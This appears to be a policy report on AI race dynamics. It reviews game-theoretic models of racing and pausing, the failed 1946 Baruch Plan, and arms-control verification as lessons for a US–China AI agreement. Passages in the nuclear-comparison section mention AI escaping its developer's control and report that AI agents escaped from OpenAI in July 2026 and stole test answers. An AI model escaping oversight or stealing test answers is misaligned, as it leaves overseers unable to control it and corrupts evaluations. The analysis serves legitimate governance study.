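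Roussel and colleagues use surveys of AI researchers to estimate a 15 percent risk of catastrophe in general, including permanent loss of control. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of respondents in one large survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. An earlier survey found a combined 31 percent chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes.

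The model should be based on how much more dangerous racing is than pausing, but the surveys asked researchers for their overall view of the future. Their answers already include some guess about how carefully companies and governments will behave. If careful development carried a 10 percent risk and racing 15 percent, a pause would lower the risk by 5 percentage points, only a third of the benefit assumed in the model.

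Another problem is that one number in the formulas sets both the risk of racing and the speed a racing state gains, so lowering the risk also makes racing less useful. Lowering that number from 15 percent to 5 raises the value of C needed for a mutual pause from 1.6 to 2.9, but reduces the value needed to pause against a racing rival from 8.9 to 5.2. It seems odd that a smaller danger should make a state more willing to pause alone.

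Separating the two removes the oddity. For equal states with W = 1, a mutual pause is stable when

risk × (1 + C) ≥ 0.39

The left side is a racing state's expected loss from catastrophe if it wins, counting both the lost prize and the harm it would suffer. The right side reflects the extra chance of victory from racing, which now stays fixed at its level in the original model.

| Risk if a racing state wins | C needed for a mutual pause | C needed to pause against a racing rival |
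|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 75% | Any | Any |

If the chance of catastrophe were 75 percent, the figure the AI Futures Project used as an illustration, a state would pause whatever its rival did, even if it thought catastrophe was no worse than losing the race. At 5 percent, even a mutual pause would hold only if the state thought catastrophe was several times worse than losing. People who disagree about whether a moratorium is in a state's interest may therefore agree about strategy and disagree only about how hard it is to control superintelligence.

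### When a shared danger restrains nobody

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan argues that the threat of a catastrophe that would hit every country does not give rivals a reason for restraint. He models the AGI race as a preemption game, in which each side can deploy AGI at any time and fears that the other will do it first. If a rival's system would destroy both countries anyway, a state faces the same destruction whether it races or not, so only the chance of winning affects its decision. In the model, states therefore deploy early even though the expected value of doing so is negative, and smaller disasters along the way don't deter them because the prize is still there.

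Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found a similar trap for companies, which divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

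Suppose, for illustration, that a company values success at 1 and catastrophe at −10, and that a rival racing alone has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Staying out is then worth −1.5 to the company. If joining the race raises the risk to 18 percent but gives the company an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, joining is worth 0.41 − 1.8 = −1.39. The company therefore joins, although it would be better off if nobody raced.

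Tan is pessimistic and Roussel and colleagues are relatively optimistic because they differ on how much one side's restraint lowers the total risk. A selfish state has a reason to hold back if doing so lowers the risk a lot, but not if its rival will cause the catastrophe anyway. With many competitors, it is more likely that one of them will cause it anyway, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same resources among more firms makes them faster and less safe. If a deal left out a capable third country, that country could also cause the catastrophe despite the members' restraint.

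The results are more encouraging for commitments. If one firm can convincingly bind itself to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. Cutting firms' resources, however, can make development less safe, because when there are few competitors, firms with more to spend may put some of it into safety. This is a reason for caution about chip limits as a safety measure, but the model assumes that companies decide how to use their resources, and a treaty could specify that too.

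The outlook for restraint is worse when rivals can also choose more hostile options, such as sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models the United States and China in a series of games where mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

Models of a one-off choice are a poor guide to a race that lasts for years. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and think the results may also apply to the United States and China. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and institutions, rises at a steady speed g. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's capability is above this threshold. Both firms then face a hazard, which is the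 chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at the smaller rate β.

They compare two strategies, racing and pacing. Racing means going at full speed whatever happens. Under pacing, equal firms that have reached the threshold advance together at speed g. If one firm gets ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader slows down or waits when that is in its interest.

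Suppose two equal firms start at the threshold, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development (g = 0.5). At full speed, their joint progress raises each firm's profits at a rate α − β of 0.1 a year. The hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, and the firms discount future profits at rate r. Starting from a profit of 1 a year, the two paths are worth

pacing: 1 / (r − 0.05)

racing: 1 / (r + λ − 0.1)

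Pacing is worth more than racing when the hazard, λ, is greater than 0.05. A hazard of 0.05 means a 5 percent chance of disaster in the first year and 39 percent over ten years. If r is 0.15, for example, pacing is worth 10, while racing is worth about 14 at a hazard of 0.02 and 7.7 at a hazard of 0.08.

This comparison treats the two firms as if they chose together. When each chooses for itself, pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same hazard, 0.05, provided each firm can see what the other is doing. Below that, either firm would do better by breaking away to race, so a promise to pace forever would not last. Above it, racing remains an equilibrium too, until the hazard passes (1 − g)α. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, that second threshold is 0.15, three times the first.

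The higher cut-off contains α instead of α − β because a firm that slows down alone loses growth without the benefit of a slower rival. When both slow down, each loses some of its own growth but suffers less from its rival's. The danger therefore has to be much greater before a leader will slow down while its rival keeps racing. Between 0.05 and 0.15, both firms would prefer pacing but could still end up racing. Above 0.15, only pacing, of the two strategies, remains an equilibrium.

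Below 0.05 the firms have no dilemma, because racing is better for both, though it may be terrible for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the harm from a disaster, so both firms would still prefer to race at a 4 percent yearly chance of human extinction. They note that firms that cared about the wider harm would find pacing easier to sustain. The same should be true of a government that values its citizens' lives, which is one reason to expect that states could agree at a lower level of danger than companies.

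Restraint also has to start early enough. At a hazard of 0.08, equal firms that have already passed the threshold will wait for safety only if it can catch up within about 2.3 years. If catching up would take longer, they lose too much by waiting and keep racing.

Rapid capability growth makes pacing less attractive to firms if safety doesn't speed up as well. Suppose automated research made development four times faster while safety advanced at its old speed. Profits would then grow at 0.4 a year under racing and still at 0.05 under pacing, so the hazard would have to exceed 0.35 before the firms preferred pacing. AI that also did safety research would lower that threshold.

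The most doubtful assumption is that everyone can see a line below which AI is perfectly safe. Researchers can't locate such a line today, and two governments would have strong reasons to disagree about where it was. In the model, the race also never ends, profits grow smoothly, and neither firm can ever put the other out of business. A state that expected a decisive advantage from superintelligence would have much more to gain from briefly speeding up than the firms in the model do.

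### Hidden models and slow news

The results so far assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models to themselves for a while before deploying them. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival finds out and responds.

In the worked example, pacing can last if each side would discover the other's racing within about one year when the hazard is 0.06, three years when it is 0.08 and almost six years when it is 0.10. Above 0.15, pacing can last however long discovery takes, although mutual racing also remains possible. If everything in the example happened four times as fast, including the discounting, these limits would be a quarter as long, and the one-year limit would become about three months.

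The earlier finding that knowledge of a close rival is dangerous comes from Armstrong and colleagues' model, where that knowledge only gives a team a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it also lets a firm punish a breach, and the prospect of punishment discourages breaches. The same disclosures could therefore make an unregulated race more dangerous but help sustain an agreement, so governments would do well to settle the terms of restraint before they reveal how close they are.

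In January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why firms with such preferences might still not stop for good. In its model, two firms advance until each decides to quit permanently, and the danger ends only when both have quit. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both eventually stop, though possibly later than a monopolist would. In one example, a monopolist would stop at a technology level of about 1.9, while two competing firms could reach about 3.5, where the hazard is nearly twice as high.

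If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, each wants to stop second, because the first to stop loses ground until its rival notices, while the danger continues. When the delay is long enough, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, even though both firms would rather stop together. With fast enough monitoring, every equilibrium ends in a stop, and the firms overshoot by about the length of the delay.

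Better monitoring can still make restraint harder if each firm suspects that the other will never stop. With faster detection, a firm that stops first can expect its rival to notice soon, but it also loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first. As detection gets faster, it can therefore make an agreement to stop simultaneously unworkable before it becomes fast enough to make one workable again. Both sides would be less tempted to wait if they agreed on a date to stop and inspectors were already in place. This reasoning makes the strong assumption that stopping is permanent. A government that ordered a pause could later lift it, so it would risk less by going first, but its rival would have less reason to trust the pause.

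### How do leaders see the risk?

In most of these models, racing becomes more attractive as the reward for winning grows, and less attractive as players come to fear catastrophe more. Tan's model is an exception, because a state that expects its rival to cause the catastrophe anyway gains nothing by holding back. Several of the others allow an equilibrium in which selfish rivals show restraint. The two that treat restraint most fully, by Roussel and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh, have a wide middle range where restraint and racing are both stable. A rational state therefore doesn't always have to race, but a shared danger won't necessarily stop it from racing.

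Where the United States and China fall depends on what their leaders believe, which a modeller has to assume. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing polls, open letters, the creation of national AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. This evidence is mostly Western, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven that draws on the same research, concedes that the major powers still seem to think racing is worth the risk.

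Greater belief in superintelligence might not help, either. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that leaders who understood the danger would also understand the prize, and would be too tempted to break out of a treaty. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, W and C would rise together. But W can't go above 1, because a state can't lose more than everything it stood to win, while C has no upper limit. Fear should therefore eventually outweigh the prize if leaders came to believe that racing was likely to end in extinction, but it might not if they thought the chance was small. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept even a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was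 to fall behind a rival.

Outsiders also cannot easily infer leaders' fears from their behaviour. A government that dismisses the danger will race, and so will one that takes it very seriously but expects its rival to race anyway. Both will buy chips, protect their laboratories and talk about winning, but only the second would accept a verifiable offer of mutual restraint.

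## Why did the plan to put atomic energy under international control fail?

In 1946 the United States offered to give up a weapon that it alone possessed. The Soviet Union was working hard to build its own atomic bomb, and both governments said they wanted to abolish the weapon. Diplomats at the United Nations negotiated for more than three years without agreeing how to do this, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines these years for lessons about AI and other new technologies. The negotiations are only one case, and historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. But great powers have rarely discussed so seriously how to avoid an arms race in a new technology.

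### Early warnings

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on controlling atomic energy, because he expected an arms race otherwise. He didn't explain how control would work. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he had mainly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

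In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, usually said it would take twenty. The first Soviet test came four years and one month after the first American one, but President Truman had believed Groves. Secrecy helped Groves win such arguments, because he could tell opponents that they didn't know the facts. His confidence also rested partly on a secret American effort to buy up the world's uranium.

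After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, proposed a bargain in which the Soviet Union would not develop a bomb, and the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use its own bombs. Some members of the cabinet thought he wanted to give Moscow the bomb. In November Vannevar Bush wrote a more detailed plan, which began with the exchange of scientific information, moved on to inspections, and ended with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, but he had already launched a crash programme in August to build a bomb.

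### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The State Department then asked five consultants for a workable plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, chaired the group, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. They reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, so *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

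The consultants began by studying a ban enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it. Making fuel for a power station involves many of the same steps as making material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to watch every step in every country. One type of uranium plant would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff as well as read meters, and they couldn't look for a kind of factory they had never heard of. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of other people's bad faith.

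The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce material for a bomb. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence. This would make inspection much easier, because any dangerous plant run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The plan was possible because nobody could make a bomb without uranium, so the Authority had a specific material to control.

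Barnard and colleagues also planned for the agreement breaking down. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize theirs. Danger signals had to come early enough for other nations to act, which is essentially the response test described earlier. A weaker part of the plan was their hope of making reactor fuel useless for bombs by "denaturing" it, or mixing in another form of the same element. This never became a reliable safeguard.

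The finished system would have been fairly balanced, but the consultants gave much less attention to how the two countries would reach it. They thought the order of the steps might determine whether governments accepted the plan, but not whether it would work, so they left that to the diplomats. They did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority was set up. If the plan broke down along the way, they wrote, the United States would be "in a favorable position". The State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could read this.

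### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and made his own changes. His speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) called for swift and certain punishment of violators and for a rule that no country could use its UN Security Council veto to escape punishment.

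OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, describes enforcement as Baruch's only major change. Zaidi and Dafoe find that he also gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining, and made a survey of uranium resources the first step. They call this survey a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States would learn about the Soviet programme early and could still abandon the process before giving up much.

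Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons. States would destroy their bombs within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (Papers Past). The Security Council would oversee the exchange of information and compliance with the treaty, and the veto would remain.

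### Who goes first?

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| First | An international authority surveys the world's uranium | A treaty bans atomic weapons |
| Next | The authority takes over dangerous plants, inspectors get access, and penalties come into force | States destroy their bombs and pass their own laws against violations |
| Last | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | The Security Council supervises compliance, subject to the veto |
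| Who is exposed in the meantime | The Soviet Union, which reveals its resources and plants while its rival still has bombs | The United States, which disarms before it can check for a secret Soviet programme |

Under the sequence the United States proposed, the Soviet Union would have shown foreigners where its mines and laboratories were before the United States gave up its bombs. This was a serious risk, because several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and American planners were struggling to find targets for lack of intelligence. Inspectors could have supplied it. If the United States had then withdrawn, it would have kept its bombs and what it had learned.

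Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, made a similar criticism in 1946. He said that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead with the plan.

The order of steps the Soviets proposed would have left the United States relying on a promise. Violators would have faced penalties under their own country's law, and the Soviet government was unlikely to punish its own violations. The United States had also sent most of its wartime army home and was counting on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

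The United States would have given up less than this suggests. It had only about seven bombs in January 1946, and because the Soviet draft would have let it keep its plants, it could presumably have made more if the treaty failed. But the small size of the stockpile was secret even from American war planners, and one of their plans that month assumed there were 196 bombs.

A compromise would have had to trade weapons for secrecy, which is harder to recover. A country can rebuild a bomb, but once a rival knows where its factories are, the country would have to move them to make them secret again. The two governments also disagreed about what each concession was worth. In December 1945, the State Department tried a looser sequence, in which a new stage could begin before the previous one was complete. But Secretary of State James Byrnes left key passages about stages out of the proposal he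 presented in Moscow, which upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back.

### The veto, inspectors and spies

Baruch defended his position on the veto by arguing that there would be little time to respond. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A long debate in the Security Council could use up much of that time.

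Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought the veto was the wrong issue for Baruch to fight over. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction was war, and other countries could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. But the veto mattered a great deal to Moscow, because the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. Baruch was therefore demanding that the Soviet Union give up an important protection for little benefit to the United States. He had also told the American public that this demand was essential, which made it hard for him to back down.

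The Soviet position on inspection softened during the year, at least on paper. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that in July Gromyko said Washington greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that they seemed to oppose any kind of checking. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved.

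The historian David Holloway describes these messages in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* and warns against reading too much into them. Stalin and Molotov wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its atomic monopoly, so they needed a reasonable-sounding alternative whether or not they wanted an agreement.

Spying made a deal harder. In February 1946 the American public learned of a Soviet spy ring, and support for international control fell sharply. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist from the British team on the Manhattan Project, had passed information to Moscow. Spying also weakened the American offer, because the United States was proposing to share some of what Soviet scientists were already getting from spies. Historians disagree about how much wartime spying affected American policy. Katherine Sibley argues that it damaged trust, while Gregg Herken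 takes the opposite view.

### From the vote to the Soviet bomb

In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report that included Baruch's proposals, with ten of its twelve members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko again asked for an early ban, but the majority insisted that a ban had to be part of a wider control treaty, according to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan could go no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

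The talks continued anyway. In March 1947 the Security Council unanimously asked for a second report, and in May 1948 a third report described a stalemate. The dispute had hardly changed by November 1948, when instructions drafted for the Soviet delegation rejected a proposal for quotas on atomic production as useless without a ban on atomic weapons. The Soviet atomic test in August 1949 surprised most American intelligence officials, and the negotiators suspended their talks that November.

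### Could the plan have succeeded?

The dispute over sequence looks like a commitment problem. Neither side could credibly promise to complete the process once the other had made itself vulnerable. If so, even two governments that sincerely wanted international control might have failed to achieve it.

But Stalin probably didn't want control at all. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians think he was unlikely to accept any form of it. He didn't seem to fear an arms race, thought he could catch up, and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, which is strong testimony, although he gave it forty years later. He added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American bombs, so there could still have been a commitment problem, with Stalin refusing only the offers he didn't believe.

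Other historians put more of the blame on Washington. Shane Maddock suggests that Baruch may have designed his plan as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians more commonly take a milder view, that Baruch thought his terms were the most the United States could safely offer and preferred no deal to softer ones. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, faults American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

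The propaganda explanation doesn't fit the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which seems to have been a sincere attempt at a workable plan. Yet the report also let the United States keep making bombs during the early stages. A more generous negotiator might have dropped the demand about the veto, but he would still have faced the dispute over who went first.

Distrust between the United States and the Soviet Union kept growing. In early 1946 the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, the American diplomat George Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" advising against cooperation with Moscow, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. By the middle of the year Truman had lost interest in a deal, and his government was negotiating mainly for propaganda. This distrust is hard to separate from the atomic talks because each made the other worse.

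Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They think only very different circumstances could have saved the plan, such as equal military power on both sides or leaders who feared an arms race much more. The historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

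Stalin's determination to build a bomb probably best explains the plan's failure in 1946, because no change in the American terms seems likely to have overcome it. But a more willing leader would still have faced the commitment problem, so that problem is the more useful lesson for later negotiators. Neither government tested the other by offering to take the first serious risk, so nobody can be sure how much each cause mattered.

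### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that comparing the two technologies can be useful even where they differ, because it can show why a policy that worked for one might fail for the other. In one of the reviewed works, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could make the same objection to an AI agreement that froze the American advantage in chips.

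In some ways, the United States and China are more evenly matched in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons in 1946. Only the United States had bombs then, so the two sides couldn't make the same concession at the same time. American and Chinese companies both train advanced models, and their governments could halt large training runs simultaneously without destroying anything. The order of inspection would still be a problem, because each side would want to see the other's data centres before it stopped and might fear what inspectors would learn from its own.

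The American government owned the bomb and could have ordered a halt, whereas the leading AI models belong to companies. Zaidi and Dafoe expected development to continue whatever governments did, though the companies' own calls for limits in 2026 make that less certain. State ownership also wouldn't guarantee that leaders knew what they had, since Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few bombs the United States possessed.

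AI would also be harder than atomic energy to put under a single authority. In the 1940s, few places used atomic energy and its economic value was unclear, so the consultants could define the dangerous work fairly narrowly. AI is already used across the economy. The blogger Signore Galilei suggests in *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) that targeted controls may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly. His example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than Baruch had wanted.

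The size of the lead may be the most worrying difference. More than three years passed between Baruch's speech and the Soviet test, and that wasn't enough time to reach an agreement. The American lead in AI is probably about six months. But a follower in AI doesn't have to wait for one decisive test, and the leader can keep moving ahead. Once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, more nuclear weapons add much less to its security, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful. Even if China matched today's best American models, both countries would have reason to keep racing.

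Spies could shorten the lead further. In another work that Hatz reviews, Toby Ord cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that even security that tight would leave rivals close behind. A developer that put off its safety research until just before it built very powerful AI would then have little time to do it.

The strongest reason to hope for a different result is that AI may endanger the country that builds it. American officials in 1946 could keep their bombs without worrying that they would act on their own. Most of these officials looked no more than about ten years ahead and expected to keep their lead, so an arms race seemed a distant danger. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could harm the leading country first, which would give that country a reason to slow down even if it trusted nobody.

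Leaders would have to believe in the danger of AI accidents before it affected their decisions. Everyone could see what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the risk of AI accidents is subtler and depends more on theory. The AI agents that escaped from OpenAI in July 2026 gave governments a real example, but they stole test answers and did nothing comparable to destroying a city.

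## When have rivals managed to limit a powerful technology?

The Baruch Plan was one of many attempts to limit weapons, and it failed. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more common than wars between states. The count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so agreements that rivals chose freely are even rarer.

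### Why arms control is rare

Two rivals who both build up their forces often end up with the same balance of power as before, and less money. They could save the money by agreeing not to arm, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat, can't be the whole reason, because a state can show that it is complying by letting inspectors in.

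Coe and Vaynman's own answer is that inspections thorough enough to reassure one state may make the other easier to attack, which they call the transparency–security trade-off. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles, for example, also sees how the base is defended and what else is there.

In their model, state A offers state B a reward for not arming. B can try to arm in secret, and in each period the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't succeeded yet, A notices it with probability τ. S is the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most A can offer as a reward. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than if A caught and punished it. If the attempt itself costs B very little, B keeps its promise when

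[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

Suppose S is 2 and G is 6. If a secret attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, A has to notice unfinished attempts at least 22 percent of the time. If that chance doubles to 20 percent, A has to notice at least half of them. Rapid capability growth would also require closer monitoring, because it would let a state cheat faster.

Inspection also has an upper limit. The more A learns about B, the more A could gain by breaking the deal and using what it knows. A deal is possible only if A needs no more inspection than B can safely allow. If inspectors could learn only whether B was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

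Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to see the palaces where he lived and the offices of the service that guarded him. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

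Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were. Limits on large warships didn't need inspectors, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could report on it. Aircraft were harder to limit, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers.

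Coe and Vaynman's third setting is the Cold War. The arms races in all three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Other explanations

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides have to want a deal before inspections can matter. They may want one for different reasons. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims, and finds that President Nixon's government pursued several at once when it negotiated limits on missile defences. A government looking for an advantage may refuse to give up a weapon even if checking compliance would be easy and safe.

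The origins of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) show how hard these explanations are to separate. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1972 the two countries agreed to a similar limit. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, which removed the need for inspectors on the ground. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, give more weight to a change in how the Soviet Union housed its missiles. It had begun putting them in underground silos, while its space rockets still took off from open pads, so American analysts could tell the two apart.

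Another, simpler explanation is that the Soviet Union was behind in 1964 and a freeze would have kept it there, as Kieninger (2016) notes in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. Its leaders wanted to negotiate only after they had caught up. All three changes probably helped, but the Soviet catch-up is the most worrying for an AI agreement, because better monitoring wouldn't remove China's reason to wait until it catches up.

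Coe and Vaynman chose a few important cases, while Vaynman and Volpe looked at all 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in modern times. Some of these technologies changed over time, so the study covers 29 episodes. Vaynman and Volpe asked how easily an observer could tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy used the technology.

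| | Easy to tell from civilian uses | Hard to tell from civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements with little difficulty. | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements often needed intrusive inspections, which states could accept. |
| **Many uses** | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. States often relied on spies or restricted inspections. | 5 episodes, including cyberweapons, drones and modern biotechnology. States reached almost no agreements. |

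Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the bottom right because it is so closely tied to civilian AI. But a limit on frontier development would apply mainly to large computing clusters, which are easier to see. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places these clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. An outsider can find the building and its power supply, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and spies.

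### Seven agreements compared

The table measures the time from a technology's first use or test to the signing of the agreement. For the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the count starts when chemists developed the main ones as refrigerants.

| Agreement | How mature was the technology? | Who led? | How did others check? | Years to signature | Did the limits hold? |
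|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Mature | Britain and the United States | Spies and press reports | 16, from HMS *Dreadnought* | Until the mid-1930s |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Established, but still improving | United States | Satellites, air samples and seismographs | 18 | Mostly, but tests continued underground |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Old weapons, but biology was about to change quickly | United States, until it ended its programme in 1969 | No inspections | 57 | No, the Soviet Union broke it on a large scale |
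| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Mature missiles, new warheads and defences | Soviet Union in launchers, United States in warheads | Satellites | 15 for long-range missiles, 11 for missile defences | Mostly, but warheads multiplied; the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Mature, with substitutes arriving | American and European companies | Reports on production and trade | 59, or 13 from the first scientific warning | Yes, with some smuggling |
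| INF Treaty, 1987 | Mature | Soviet Union, in numbers | Satellites and inspections | About 30 | Until 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Mature | The United States and Russia had the largest stocks | Inspections, including of private industry | 78 | Mostly, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |

None of these agreements came within ten years of the capability first appearing. Negotiations could be much shorter once governments wanted a deal. Diplomats finished the Washington treaty in about three months, and the two SALT agreements took two and a half years from the start of talks. Talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles (INF) took about seven years, including a break. If AI becomes able to fully automate AI research between 2028 and 2032, governments have two to six years left, so they would have to start soon and negotiate as quickly as in the faster cases.

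States often saved time by leaving out whatever was hardest to check. In early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check that suspicious tremors were not underground nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Daley explains that neither number followed directly from the science, since each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept. They eventually banned tests only in the air, in space and under water, where they didn't need inspectors.

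The INF talks went further by changing the inspections. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but its own officials decided they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories either. The Soviet Union made a banned missile and a permitted one at the same plant. American engineers designed a sensor for the factory gate that both governments could accept, because it could tell which type was leaving without revealing the permitted missile's technical details.

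Inspections also worry companies. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical manufacturers pressed for limits on inspections in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets. AI developers would have similar concerns. Only two major non-nuclear arms control agreements since 1945 have required verification, one covering chemical weapons and the other conventional forces in Europe, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

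A treaty may last without working. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. The history of the biological weapons ban lends some support to this claim. But the United States did leave the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of breaking it.

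### How multiple warheads escaped SALT I

In the late 1960s the United States developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allowed one missile to carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. MIRVs were a cheap way to add firepower and could overwhelm the missile defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. The United States first tested them on 16 August 1968.

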